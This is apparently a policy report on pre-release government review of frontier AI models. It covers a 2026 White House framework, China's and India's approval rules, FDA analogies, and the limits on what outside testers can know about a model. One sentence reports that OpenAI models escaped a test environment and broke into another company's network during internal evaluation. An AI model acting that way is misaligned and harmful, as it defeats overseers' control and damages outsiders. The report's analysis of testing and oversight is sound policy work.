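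Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended or heard about a White House briefing on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. Various officials carry out the review instead of a single office, so it is uncertain who would be accountable for a bad decision. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to store the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

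The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This gap is strange because a check before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that developers of open models would face fewer obstacles but feared losing customers to closed models that seemed to have government approval.

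Secrecy might also keep companies that weren't briefed from volunteering for the review, because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to (Semafor, *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right called on the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At the end of that month, six companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

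Developers kept releasing models through the autumn, including OpenAI's Astra and, in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Because the threshold is classified and the framework is private, outsiders have to rely on what companies and officials choose to disclose about whether the government reviewed a model, for how long, and what it asked the developer to change. The disputes of June and July became public largely because customers lost access or had to wait, so a review that caused no visible delay could go almost unnoticed.

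### Licensing by another name

Critics from different political camps have said these events amount to a licensing system, though no licensing law created one. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described "a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules, according to Roytburg and Nolan. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result looked likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under President Biden.

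The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest version of the charge in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the president has taken control of the standards models must meet, who gets them early, and when the public can have them, without explicit authority from Congress. It treats the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI accepted its "voluntary" preview two weeks after that order.

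When asked about the green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases, and that any testing or meetings were voluntary. The official also said the June order bars mandatory licensing.

That is probably an accurate description of the law for GPT-5.6, but it doesn't fit Fable and Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the letter that ended the controls, which said "a license is no longer required" to export or transfer the models. So for 18 days, Anthropic had needed a licence to give foreigners access.

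The critics overstate their case a little. The Commerce Department used powers that Congress had delegated to it, even if Congress did not have chatbots in mind at the time, and two interventions in one month don't prove that every release now needs federal approval. There is also no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI with export controls. But a developer deciding whether to refuse a request would be foolish to ignore what had just happened to its rival. If a company could lose its main product overnight by refusing, calling the request voluntary tells us little about how much choice it had.

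Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked for the missing rules in a letter dated 3 August and released the next day (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns. Their nine questions included how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, how a company can submit evidence or appeal, and what legal authority supports changes that officials request informally. They also asked how the government keeps records of such changes when it raises the possibility of export controls.

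The senators feared that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They cited the share price of one Chinese lab, which roughly doubled after the June suspension. This is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but a hospital or bank would have good reason to hesitate before building its systems on a model that could be withdrawn without warning.

Most of these critics don't object to a government veto in principle. Anthropic said on the day of the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Adam Schiff, one of the five senators, later introduced the MONITOR Act.

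### The risk of political misuse

An official who can delay a release can do so for reasons unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while a rival his family has invested in goes ahead, or who demands changes to what a model says as a condition of release.

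The think tank gives reasons to take these hypothetical cases seriously. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The administration had also issued an order against what it called "woke AI". The Commerce Department then acted against the same company without disclosing its evidence, which was bound to raise suspicion.

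The record doesn't establish retaliation. OpenAI had recently signed a contract with the Defense Department for work on classified systems, and officials delayed its model too. OpenAI received a request before launch and Anthropic an order after it, but the timing and the two companies' products could explain some of that difference. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, or one that another administration would have taken. Nobody outside government can check, because the public record would look much the same whether officials acted honestly on good evidence or vindictively with none.

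### China's filing system

China has far more experience than the United States with requiring approval for AI releases. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes chatbots for the general public. Chinese law calls this a filing instead of a licence, but at launch it works much like a licence, because a company can't lawfully offer such a service to the public without completing the filing.

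A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks the company must test for, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and the special demands of sensitive uses such as medical advice. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. Staff must inspect at least 4,000 items of training data by hand.

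The company can run this assessment itself or hire someone to do it, so even here the developer produces much of the evidence. It then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. That office does its own testing, and then the national office makes the final decision.

The first approvals came quickly. Baidu, which had unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023, opened it to the public on 31 August, 16 days after the rules took effect. Others have waited longer. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked its peers what to change, and passed on its second attempt after months. The regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Applications built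 on a model that has already completed the process can use a simpler local registration.

China shows that a state can approve AI services in large numbers, using written tests and pass marks. But the tests mostly concern what a chatbot says. The 2024 standard mentions malware, weapons and self-replication as longer-term concerns but sets no pass mark for them. Companies also don't have to file before developing a model, using it internally or offering it only abroad. A Chinese developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone attack a power grid must still decide for itself how to test for this and how to act on the result.

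### India's two-week permission rule

India's attempt was much briefer. In February 2024 a minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory requiring online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in India, and to report on their compliance within 15 days.

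The ministry didn't explain how to tell whether a model was unreliable, what tests a model had to pass to get permission or how soon the ministry would answer. Founders and investors protested, and Chandrasekhar said on 4 March that the rule was for large platforms, not start-ups. He also described seeking permission as an insurance policy for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label unreliable models.

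India's government announced an approval system for AI models but had no one to review them. If platforms had complied, officials would have had to either approve models they hadn't examined or block most of them. The government had no means of deciding which models could be released, so the decision went back to the companies almost immediately.

### What the cases can support as evidence

The US government showed that regulators can move fast when it took Fable offline within hours and cleared GPT-5.6 in under two weeks. But cabinet secretaries were handling one or two models at a time, with the developers' best engineers on call, so we can infer little about how quickly an ordinary agency would review a steady stream of releases. China's system handles many more models, but its reviews can take months and address easier questions.

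The cases are more discouraging about whether governments can set clear criteria. China's pass marks are the clearest, largely because the state checks answers against a list of forbidden content. Whether a model gives an attacker dangerous help is harder to judge. There is a fair argument for keeping some American tests secret, since publishing a cyber benchmark would let developers train their models to its questions and show hostile governments what the NSA looks for. But that doesn't justify hiding who decides, how long they have or how to appeal. The senators asked for a public answer with a classified annex, which would be an easy way to publish the process while keeping sensitive test details secret.

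Political influence entered the process without any scandal. China's standard lists political content first, and India's advisory came days after a chatbot gave an embarrassing answer about its prime minister. Governments are likely to want to use a safety veto to control speech as well. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make that harder to do quietly, but they would not stop a legislature from writing political criteria into the law.

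We can't tell from these cases whether outside approval makes AI safer. Nobody has published a before-and-after comparison of models that shows how much risk the American interventions removed. If Anthropic's tests are right, the one jailbreak with a detailed public account exposed abilities that weaker models already had. The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 may have prevented a serious attack, or it may only have kept a useful tool from people defending their networks. A check on public release also can't catch dangers that arise during internal testing. In July, according to the senators' letter, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network.

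## How far drug approval is a model for AI

People who want frontier models to wait for outside approval often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. In 2023 the emeritus professor Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI", as Carpenter and Ezell recount. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, later said the Trump administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff then distanced the president from the remark, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control.

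The FDA is a good test case for whether outside approval can replace a company's own judgment, because its decisions on drug safety have overridden companies' decisions for decades.

### How the FDA approves a drug

A company first tests a promising molecule in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA the animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trials. The agency then has 30 days to review the plan, and it can block a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, the agency rarely does so. More often it suggests improvements, which the company can ignore if the trial meets federal standards.

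The trials expose more people as the evidence improves.

| Phase | Who takes the drug | Length | What the company wants to learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 volunteers or patients | Several months | What dose people can tolerate | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to two years | More about side effects, and how to design the large trials | About 33% |
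| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | One to four years | Whether the drug helps, and what rarer harms it causes | 25–30% |

Multiplying the last column gives about six drugs in every hundred that get through all three phases.

The company then files an application containing everything it knows about the drug, including reports on every study. The FDA's *Step 4* explains that the agency's doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists each review their own part, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, altered or missing data. A senior official makes the decision, normally within 6 to 10 months. All drugs have side effects, so the FDA calls a drug "safe" if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. If the FDA doesn't approve the drug, it sends the company a letter with the reasons, and the company can run more studies, ask for a hearing or withdraw the application.

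The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, described on its label. It keeps collecting reports of side effects afterwards, because trials can't catch everything. For serious illnesses without a satisfactory treatment, it can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that probably predicts a benefit to patients. Most HIV drugs reached the market this way, on evidence that they lowered the amount of virus in the blood. Their makers had to keep studying whether patients did better, and the FDA can withdraw an accelerated approval if later studies don't confirm the early results.

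### Why a veto leads to more testing

Companies would do some of this testing anyway, if only to avoid lawsuits. Carpenter and Ting's 2007 paper, *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, uses a mathematical model to show why a veto makes them do more. In the model, nobody knows the quality of a firm's product for certain, but the firm has a better idea than the regulator. The firm can pay for a test, apply for approval or give up, and the regulator sees every test result. Both want good products on the market, but the regulator has a higher standard.

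Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and a regulator approves only products with an expected quality of at least 0.41. The firm knows whether its product is promising, with an expected quality of 0.40, or weaker, at 0.30. Without a regulator, it would sell either one immediately, since a test would cost money and wouldn't change its decision. If each estimate carries the weight of ten earlier trials, one successful test raises the promising product's expected quality from 4/10 to 5/11, or about 0.45, which is enough for approval. The weaker product needs two successes, because the first raises its expected quality from 3/10 to only 4/11, or about 0.36, and the second to 5/12, or just under 0.42. The firm, not the regulator, runs and pays for these tests, because it has no other way to reach the market.

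The regulator still makes mistakes because, after a single success, it can't tell the promising product from a weak one that succeeded by chance. If it approves every such application, some weak products get through, and if it refuses them all, it rejects good ones. Carpenter and Ting find that a regulator that knew what the firm knows, and could run its own tests, would avoid both errors.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, follow the regulator's belief that a product is good as results come in. The firm stops testing when that belief is high enough for approval, or so low that more tests aren't worth the money. If *G* is the benefit of approving a good product and *L* is the harm from approving a bad one, the regulator breaks even at a belief of

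*q* = *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a bad approval does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, the regulator must be at least 90% sure.

A firm that gets only one chance to apply will test until the regulator is 90% sure and then stop. A regulator that can send the firm back for more evidence will demand more than that, because the firm pays for the testing. But a higher standard makes firms give up sooner after disappointing early results. Henry and Ottaviani show that the regulator does better if it commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard than it would otherwise require. Firms then keep testing products they would have dropped, and both sides gain. For AI, this is a practical argument for publishing the standard before testing starts, which the White House did not do with its 2026 review framework.

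Henry and Ottaviani find that when tests or delays are costly, society can be better off leaving more of the decision to the firm rather than the regulator, even though more bad products then reach the market.

All of this depends on the regulator seeing the tests. Henry and Ottaviani note that a firm could keep its results private and reveal them later without changing the outcome, but only if the regulator knew how long the testing had lasted. Otherwise the firm could report only a lucky run of results. A veto over AI releases might then reward selective testing more than thorough testing.

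The models also assume that a firm that gives up on approval gets nothing. A drug company can't do much with a drug it isn't allowed to sell, but an AI developer that gives up still has a trained AI model that it can use for its own research and coding. A veto over release therefore puts less pressure on the developer.

### Decisions the FDA does not make

The FDA's approval system is the strongest in medicine, yet it relies on companies to do most of the rejecting. Companies choose which molecules to pursue, and they drop most of them without applying for approval. Of the 16,723 drugs in Carpenter and Ting's data that had reached human trials, companies had submitted only 2,789, or 16.7%, for approval. They had abandoned the others or left them undecided. Companies also decide when they have enough evidence to apply, and whether to carry on after a refusal.

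Once a drug is on sale, doctors may prescribe it for uses the FDA has not approved. This off-label use relies on the doctor's judgment about the particular patient. A general-purpose model has so many uses that no approver could review more than a few, so most of its uses would be off-label, usually with nobody in the doctor's role.

The FDA also depends on companies to finish the research they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite figures for a sample of drugs approved in 2008, showing that companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to follow-up studies five years later. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that companies have the strongest reason to cooperate before they enter the market, and that the agency's power drops sharply afterwards. An AI approver should therefore ask for as much as it can before release. It would have one advantage over the FDA,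 though, because frontier developers release new models every few months, and a company that broke its promises would soon need the approver's goodwill again.

### What would an AI approver approve?

Carpenter and Ezell's first condition for approval regulation is a product the regulator can identify. For the FDA, this is usually a molecule. A company must show that the drug it will sell is the one it tested, and a change of supplier can delay approval if it alters the chemistry.

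The product is harder to define for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 than for a drug. Like their predecessors, they share one underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has stronger safeguards.

If the approver treated the underlying model as the product, it would make one decision for both Fable and Mythos. It could assume that the safeguards might fail, and keep Fable from the public because of what Mythos can do. Or it could approve the model because Fable's filters worked well, and Anthropic could later weaken those filters without asking for approval.

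If the product were defined as the model together with its filters and permitted users, Fable and Mythos would need separate approvals. This definition fits the risks much better, but every change to a filter, like those Anthropic made to Fable 5 after launch, could then create a new product. The approver would have to agree beforehand on which changes the developer could make without new approval.

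Drug regulators can treat one molecule differently depending on how a company sells it. Americans can buy low-dose ibuprofen in any pharmacy, for example, but need a prescription for stronger tablets. A customer can get round the limit by swallowing more of the low-dose tablets, much as a user can get round an AI model's filter with a jailbreak. Jailbreaking is the more serious problem because the user may be trying to harm other people, whereas someone who takes too much ibuprofen mostly harms themselves.

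Customers can also change the product. Carpenter and Ezell note that fine-tuning a model or building it into other software can alter its risks. These changes make it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but an incident caused by a faulty Fable filter would be poor evidence about Mythos.

Researchers disagree about whether the AI model itself should need approval. AI Now thinks FDA-style review works best on finished applications, because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on 20 expert interviews, recommends requiring approval for the model and further approval for high-risk uses. The institute has the better argument for the dangers that the bills in Congress address. A medical regulator can check a diagnostic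 tool built on Claude, but no specialist regulator is responsible when someone asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen.

For a closed model, an approver could probably define the product well enough as a particular combination of weights, safeguards and users. If the weights are downloadable, anyone can remove the safeguards, so the approver would have to judge the model as if it had none.

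### The other five conditions

The regulator must also be able to identify the firms. In 2026 this is fairly easy for frontier models, because only a handful of companies can afford to train them. It is harder to identify the many businesses that adapt these models, and they may change the risks without having the developer's expertise or information. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that cheaper training methods could allow many smaller organizations to build powerful models.

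AI falls furthest short on the next condition, measurable risk. Drug regulators have a good idea of what can go wrong. Many medicines can harm the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades learning to detect the damage and estimate its likelihood. If a side effect affects one person in a thousand, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has about a 95% chance of producing at least one case.

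AI testers can run far more trials than that, since it costs little to ask a model the same question ten thousand times. But testers' questions are not a random sample of what attackers will try, so a low failure rate can't be converted into a probability of disaster. There may also be dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

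AI evaluations are a lot like surrogate endpoints in drug trials. A virology score stands in for how much a model would help a real attacker, which testers can't measure directly. A drug company can eventually compare its surrogate with what happens to patients, but nobody would run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon. Cyber tests are better because testers can check whether a model has produced a working exploit, but the tests still don't measure how much damage attackers would do with it.

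Another condition is that the regulator can observe the testing. The FDA knows about drug trials because companies need its permission and have to recruit volunteers. An AI developer can run thousands of evaluations on its own computers without telling anyone. CAISI's voluntary agreements let it run its own tests, but those don't show it all the tests a developer runs. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where US agencies employed over 60,000 examiners in 2022. Frontier AI does not meet this condition today, but a law could change that by placing evaluators inside the companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act would.

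Regulators also have to be able to observe development. A large training run needs so much computing power that a cloud provider would notice it, but fine-tuning needs far less, and a developer with its own data centre has no outside provider to report it. A regulator also can't easily watch what companies do abroad. The condition therefore holds for public releases, which companies can hardly hide from their customers, but only partly for the development that precedes them.

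The last condition is an industry structure that supports the regulator. In medicine, doctors decide who gets a drug, insurers can refuse to pay for it, and ethics boards review trials. AI Now calls doctors and insurers "an important second line of defense" when the FDA has not been rigorous enough. Frontier AI has few enough companies for a regulator to supervise, but it has hardly any of these other checks. Anthropic's screening of Mythos customers is a bit like requiring a prescription, but Anthropic, rather than an independent doctor, decides who gets its product.

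None of this rules out approval, and Carpenter and Ezell say AI might meet the conditions later, through new policies or changes in the industry. Lawmakers could fix much of what is missing on testing and development by requiring access, but they can't create a reliable way to measure catastrophic risk by passing a law.

### What companies learn when they have to prove something

According to AI Now, the most important lesson from the FDA is that requiring approval produces knowledge. The institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people understood little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that can't sell its product without evidence will pay for research it would otherwise skip. The FDA adds its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's, and publishes part of what it learns. AI Now contrasts this with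 fines, which rich technology companies can treat as a normal business expense.

The Ada Lovelace Institute makes a similar case for putting the burden of proof on the developer. A former FDA chief counsel told the institute that because companies must demonstrate safety and effectiveness, "there is interest in educating the FDA about the technology". A developer that needs approval has a reason to explain what its evaluations mean, but if the government must prove danger instead, the developer may do better by staying quiet.

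Carpenter and Ezell describe FDA standards as developing alongside research in pharmacology, statistics and cancer, much of it done outside the agency. The FDA's veto over new drugs gave companies a reason to use better methods, but other scientists had to invent many of them. An AI approver would likewise need a healthy research field to draw on.

Approval also doesn't guarantee that the public will learn anything. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the FDA publishes only a summary of the safety and effectiveness evidence after approving a product. The American AI reviews of 2026 were even more secretive, and the public did not learn what OpenAI had changed before launching GPT-5.6. If the whole industry is supposed to learn from approvals, the law has to require publication, except for details that would help attackers.

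AI Now also wants companies to show that their products work. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms, while AI policy has concentrated on harms. That criticism of AI policy is fair, but a trial can check a drug maker's claim that its drug treats a particular disease. A model that can write a poem, fix a program and explain a tax form has no equivalent claim to test.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

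An approver can approve a bad product, or refuse or delay a good one. In September 2004, Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx after a trial showed that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist linked the drug to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003.

The FDA's critics cite its slow approval of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. Out of Control points out that the agency approved the beta-blocker propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The physician William Wardell estimated that the delay in introducing a related drug, alprenolol, caused over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call this estimate plausible but note that it was not based on a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no study confirming it.

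The critics are right that regulators have a reason to be too cautious. If an approved drug kills people, investigators can often find the victims and blame the agency. People who die waiting for a drug are much harder to identify.

*Out of Control* argues that delay would do even more harm with AI than with drugs. A late drug holds back the treatment of one disease, while a late model could hold back medical research, fraud detection, cyber defence and much else at once. But a general-purpose model can also do harm in many fields. In Henry and Ottaviani's formula, wider usefulness raises *G* and wider danger raises *L*, and the regulator's break-even point depends on the ratio between them. Being general-purpose is therefore not in itself a reason to regulate a model more or less strictly.

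People waiting for a new model can also keep using the old one, so they lose only the improvement, while someone with an untreatable disease has no existing treatment to use. The improvement may still matter a great deal, especially to defenders who need to find flaws in their software before attackers get a similar model.

The essay's comparison of timescales is misleading. It contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug typically takes to get from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months an AI model often stays current. But most of a drug's time goes on research and human trials, and the FDA's own review takes months. AI evaluations don't have to wait for patients to respond to treatment. Even so, a ten-month review would use up most of a model's commercial life, so an AI approver could not copy the FDA's timetable.

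Out of Control also objects that approval favours large companies, which can afford the paperwork, and that a ban on unapproved text-generating software might violate the First Amendment. The first problem is less serious if the law covers only frontier developers, which are already large. The constitutional problem is harder to dismiss, because an American approver would decide in advance whether the public could use a tool that produces speech.

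### Which parts carry over

The FDA's gradual expansion of human trials is a good model for AI. A company needs permission before it gives a new drug to anyone, and a few dozen people take the drug before a few thousand do. AI developers already release models in stages, first to staff, then to partners and finally to the public, but they decide for themselves when to move to the next stage. An outside approver could make those decisions instead. To match the FDA, its control would have to start before staff use the model, as the SAFE AI Act draft proposes and the MONITOR Act does not.

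Requiring approval would also give AI developers an incentive to produce evidence, as it does for drug companies, as long as the approver can see the testing and the developer can't get most of what it wants by using the system internally.

Drug approval is a poor model for the final verdict on an AI release. The FDA can override a drug company's opinion about safety because both sides broadly accept the same kinds of trials and statistics as evidence. No agreed method exists for assessing the worst risks from AI, so an approver's verdict would be an expert opinion from someone who doesn't profit from the release. That opinion is worth having as a veto, but it gives the developer little reason to stop making its own judgment.

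The FDA gained its present powers in stages. Under a 1906 law, the government could inspect most drugs and remove them only after they were on sale. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent had killed more than a hundred people, companies were required to submit safety evidence before selling a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad, they were also required to prove that a drug worked. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators could also start with lighter rules and learn from experience. But they acknowledge that the most severe AI risks might leave no way to recover, in which case waiting for a disaster to justify stricter rules would be a serious mistake.

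## What an outside approver can know about a model

Carpenter and Ezell describe how the FDA follows a drug's trials on roughly the same schedule as the company that runs them. An AI developer, by contrast, can train and test a model for months before any outsider hears of it. This information asymmetry limits an outside approver, who can't sensibly overrule a developer without knowing most of what the developer knows.

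An approver deciding on a release could be missing four kinds of information. The developer may withhold results. It may have made little effort to bring out the model's abilities, and an outsider can't tell this from the test score. It may release a different version from the one the approver examined. Finally, some facts about a model aren't known to anyone, including the people who trained it.

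### Results the developer keeps to itself

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

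Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the judgment was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which people who had only the public version of Anthropic's report had little reason to suspect.

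An approver that relied on developers' summaries would be in the same position as the public. Selective reporting could mislead it even if every number it received was correct. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one test. If the developer runs three independent tests and submits only the best result, the chance that it submits a pass rises to 49%.

The obvious remedy is to require developers to disclose all results, including those from failed and abandoned tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, according to METR (2026). That is generous, but an outsider can't tell from the scores whether any were left out. Carpenter and Ezell add that developers may not document some internal testing, so a disclosure rule would also have to require them to keep records. Lawmakers could also make developers register important tests before running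 them, as medical researchers do with trials. Registration would be impractical for engineers' small daily checks, but workable for the tests that a safety framework relies on.

Penalties for false statements would deter outright lies, but they wouldn't have changed Anthropic's wording in August, because "not yet by a factor of 2" matched its central estimate. These penalties work best when the approver asks narrow questions. A developer can truthfully call a speed-up "significant" whether it is a factor of 1.3 or 2.5. But if it has to report its central estimate, its range and every measure it used, it can't legally leave out a bad number.

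Someone also has to be able to check the answers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. If those bodies lacked that power, companies would have little to fear from the law's penalties.

Even when a developer discloses everything to an approver, the public sees less than the approver does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of its best evidence because Anthropic removed details that it said could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts. That seems a fair compromise to protect trade secrets, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning,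 as they would have to with a government approver.

### Effort the approver cannot see

Poor elicitation is harder to detect than a missing result, because a half-hearted test still produces a genuine score.

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a safe model fails the test 5% of the time by mistake. With good elicitation, the test catches 80% of dangerous models. With weak elicitation, it catches 40%. If 1,000 models take the test, the results look like this:

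| | Good elicitation | Weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass, out of 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Safe models that pass, out of 900 | 855 | 855 |
| All models that pass | 875 | 915 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 2.3% | 6.6% |

In general, if *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of safe models that fail by mistake, then

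chance of danger after a pass = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Weak elicitation nearly triples the risk that remains after a pass, but the certificate looks the same. The approver couldn't easily spot the problem from its overall record, because the pass rate rises only from 87.5% to 91.5%. If it reviewed a dozen models a year, it would see about one extra pass every two years. If it thought good and weak elicitation equally likely, it should put the risk after a pass at about 4.5%.

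The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the true share of dangerous models could be far lower. If it were one in a hundred, a model that passed would have a 0.2% chance of being dangerous after testing with good elicitation, and a 0.6% chance after testing with weak elicitation. Both risks are much smaller than in the one-in-ten case, but the risk is still three times as high with weak elicitation as with good.

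Drug companies have more reason than AI developers to test carefully. A careless trial may fail to show that a drug works, which hurts the company's application, whereas an AI developer that searches carelessly for dangerous abilities may find none and get its approval sooner. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since a team with a launch date can stop looking a bit early.

An approver can ask how the developer did its testing. Before GPT-5's release, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Asking takes little effort and is worthwhile, but the approver still has to trust the developer's answers.

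Approval would be safer if the approver ran its own tests. Suppose the developer's test catches only 40% of dangerous models, the approver's catches 80%, and the two tests err independently. A model that passes both then has about a 1.5% chance of being dangerous. However, almost 10% of safe models would fail at least one test, up from 5% with the developer's test alone.

### Levels of access

The kind of access an approver has determines how much it can find out for itself.

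| Access | What it can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the model answers requests, and whether simple tricks get past its safeguards | Abilities behind a refusal |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How well the released safeguards work |
| Reasoning text | Whether a low score comes from inability, refusal or lack of effort | Anything the model doesn't write down |
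| Weights | Activity inside the model, and abilities that appear after further training | Results of the developer's own tests |
| Staff and documents | How the developer tested, what it left out, and what happened during internal use | Problems that nobody noticed or recorded |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving testers more access when the stakes are higher. For a minor update, queries and a little background information might be enough. Testers might need the weights and comprehensive information when a model is a major advance, or when the decision to release it depends on their results. Under pre-approval, the decision always depends on the results, so an approver would have a strong claim to the fullest access. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), testers in most current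 third-party evaluations can typically only query the model and can't see its internals.

Developers have good reasons to limit outside access. A tester could leak a way round the safeguards, or misuse a version that has none. Even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can help outsiders work out its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, and software that lets testers analyse the weights without copying them. These methods would probably work for a small number of vetted people, though each extra person with access makes a leak more likely.

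Outsiders can study a model without asking permission if its weights are downloadable. METR reports in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. But outsiders get the weights only when the public does, which is too late to decide whether the model should be released.

### How long testers get

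Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Testers often get far less time, judging by *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled from public documents with the help of an AI model. The table combines some of the list's entries with METR's more recent accounts.

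| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | A one-week window, with at least two or three days of deliberate attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
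| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |

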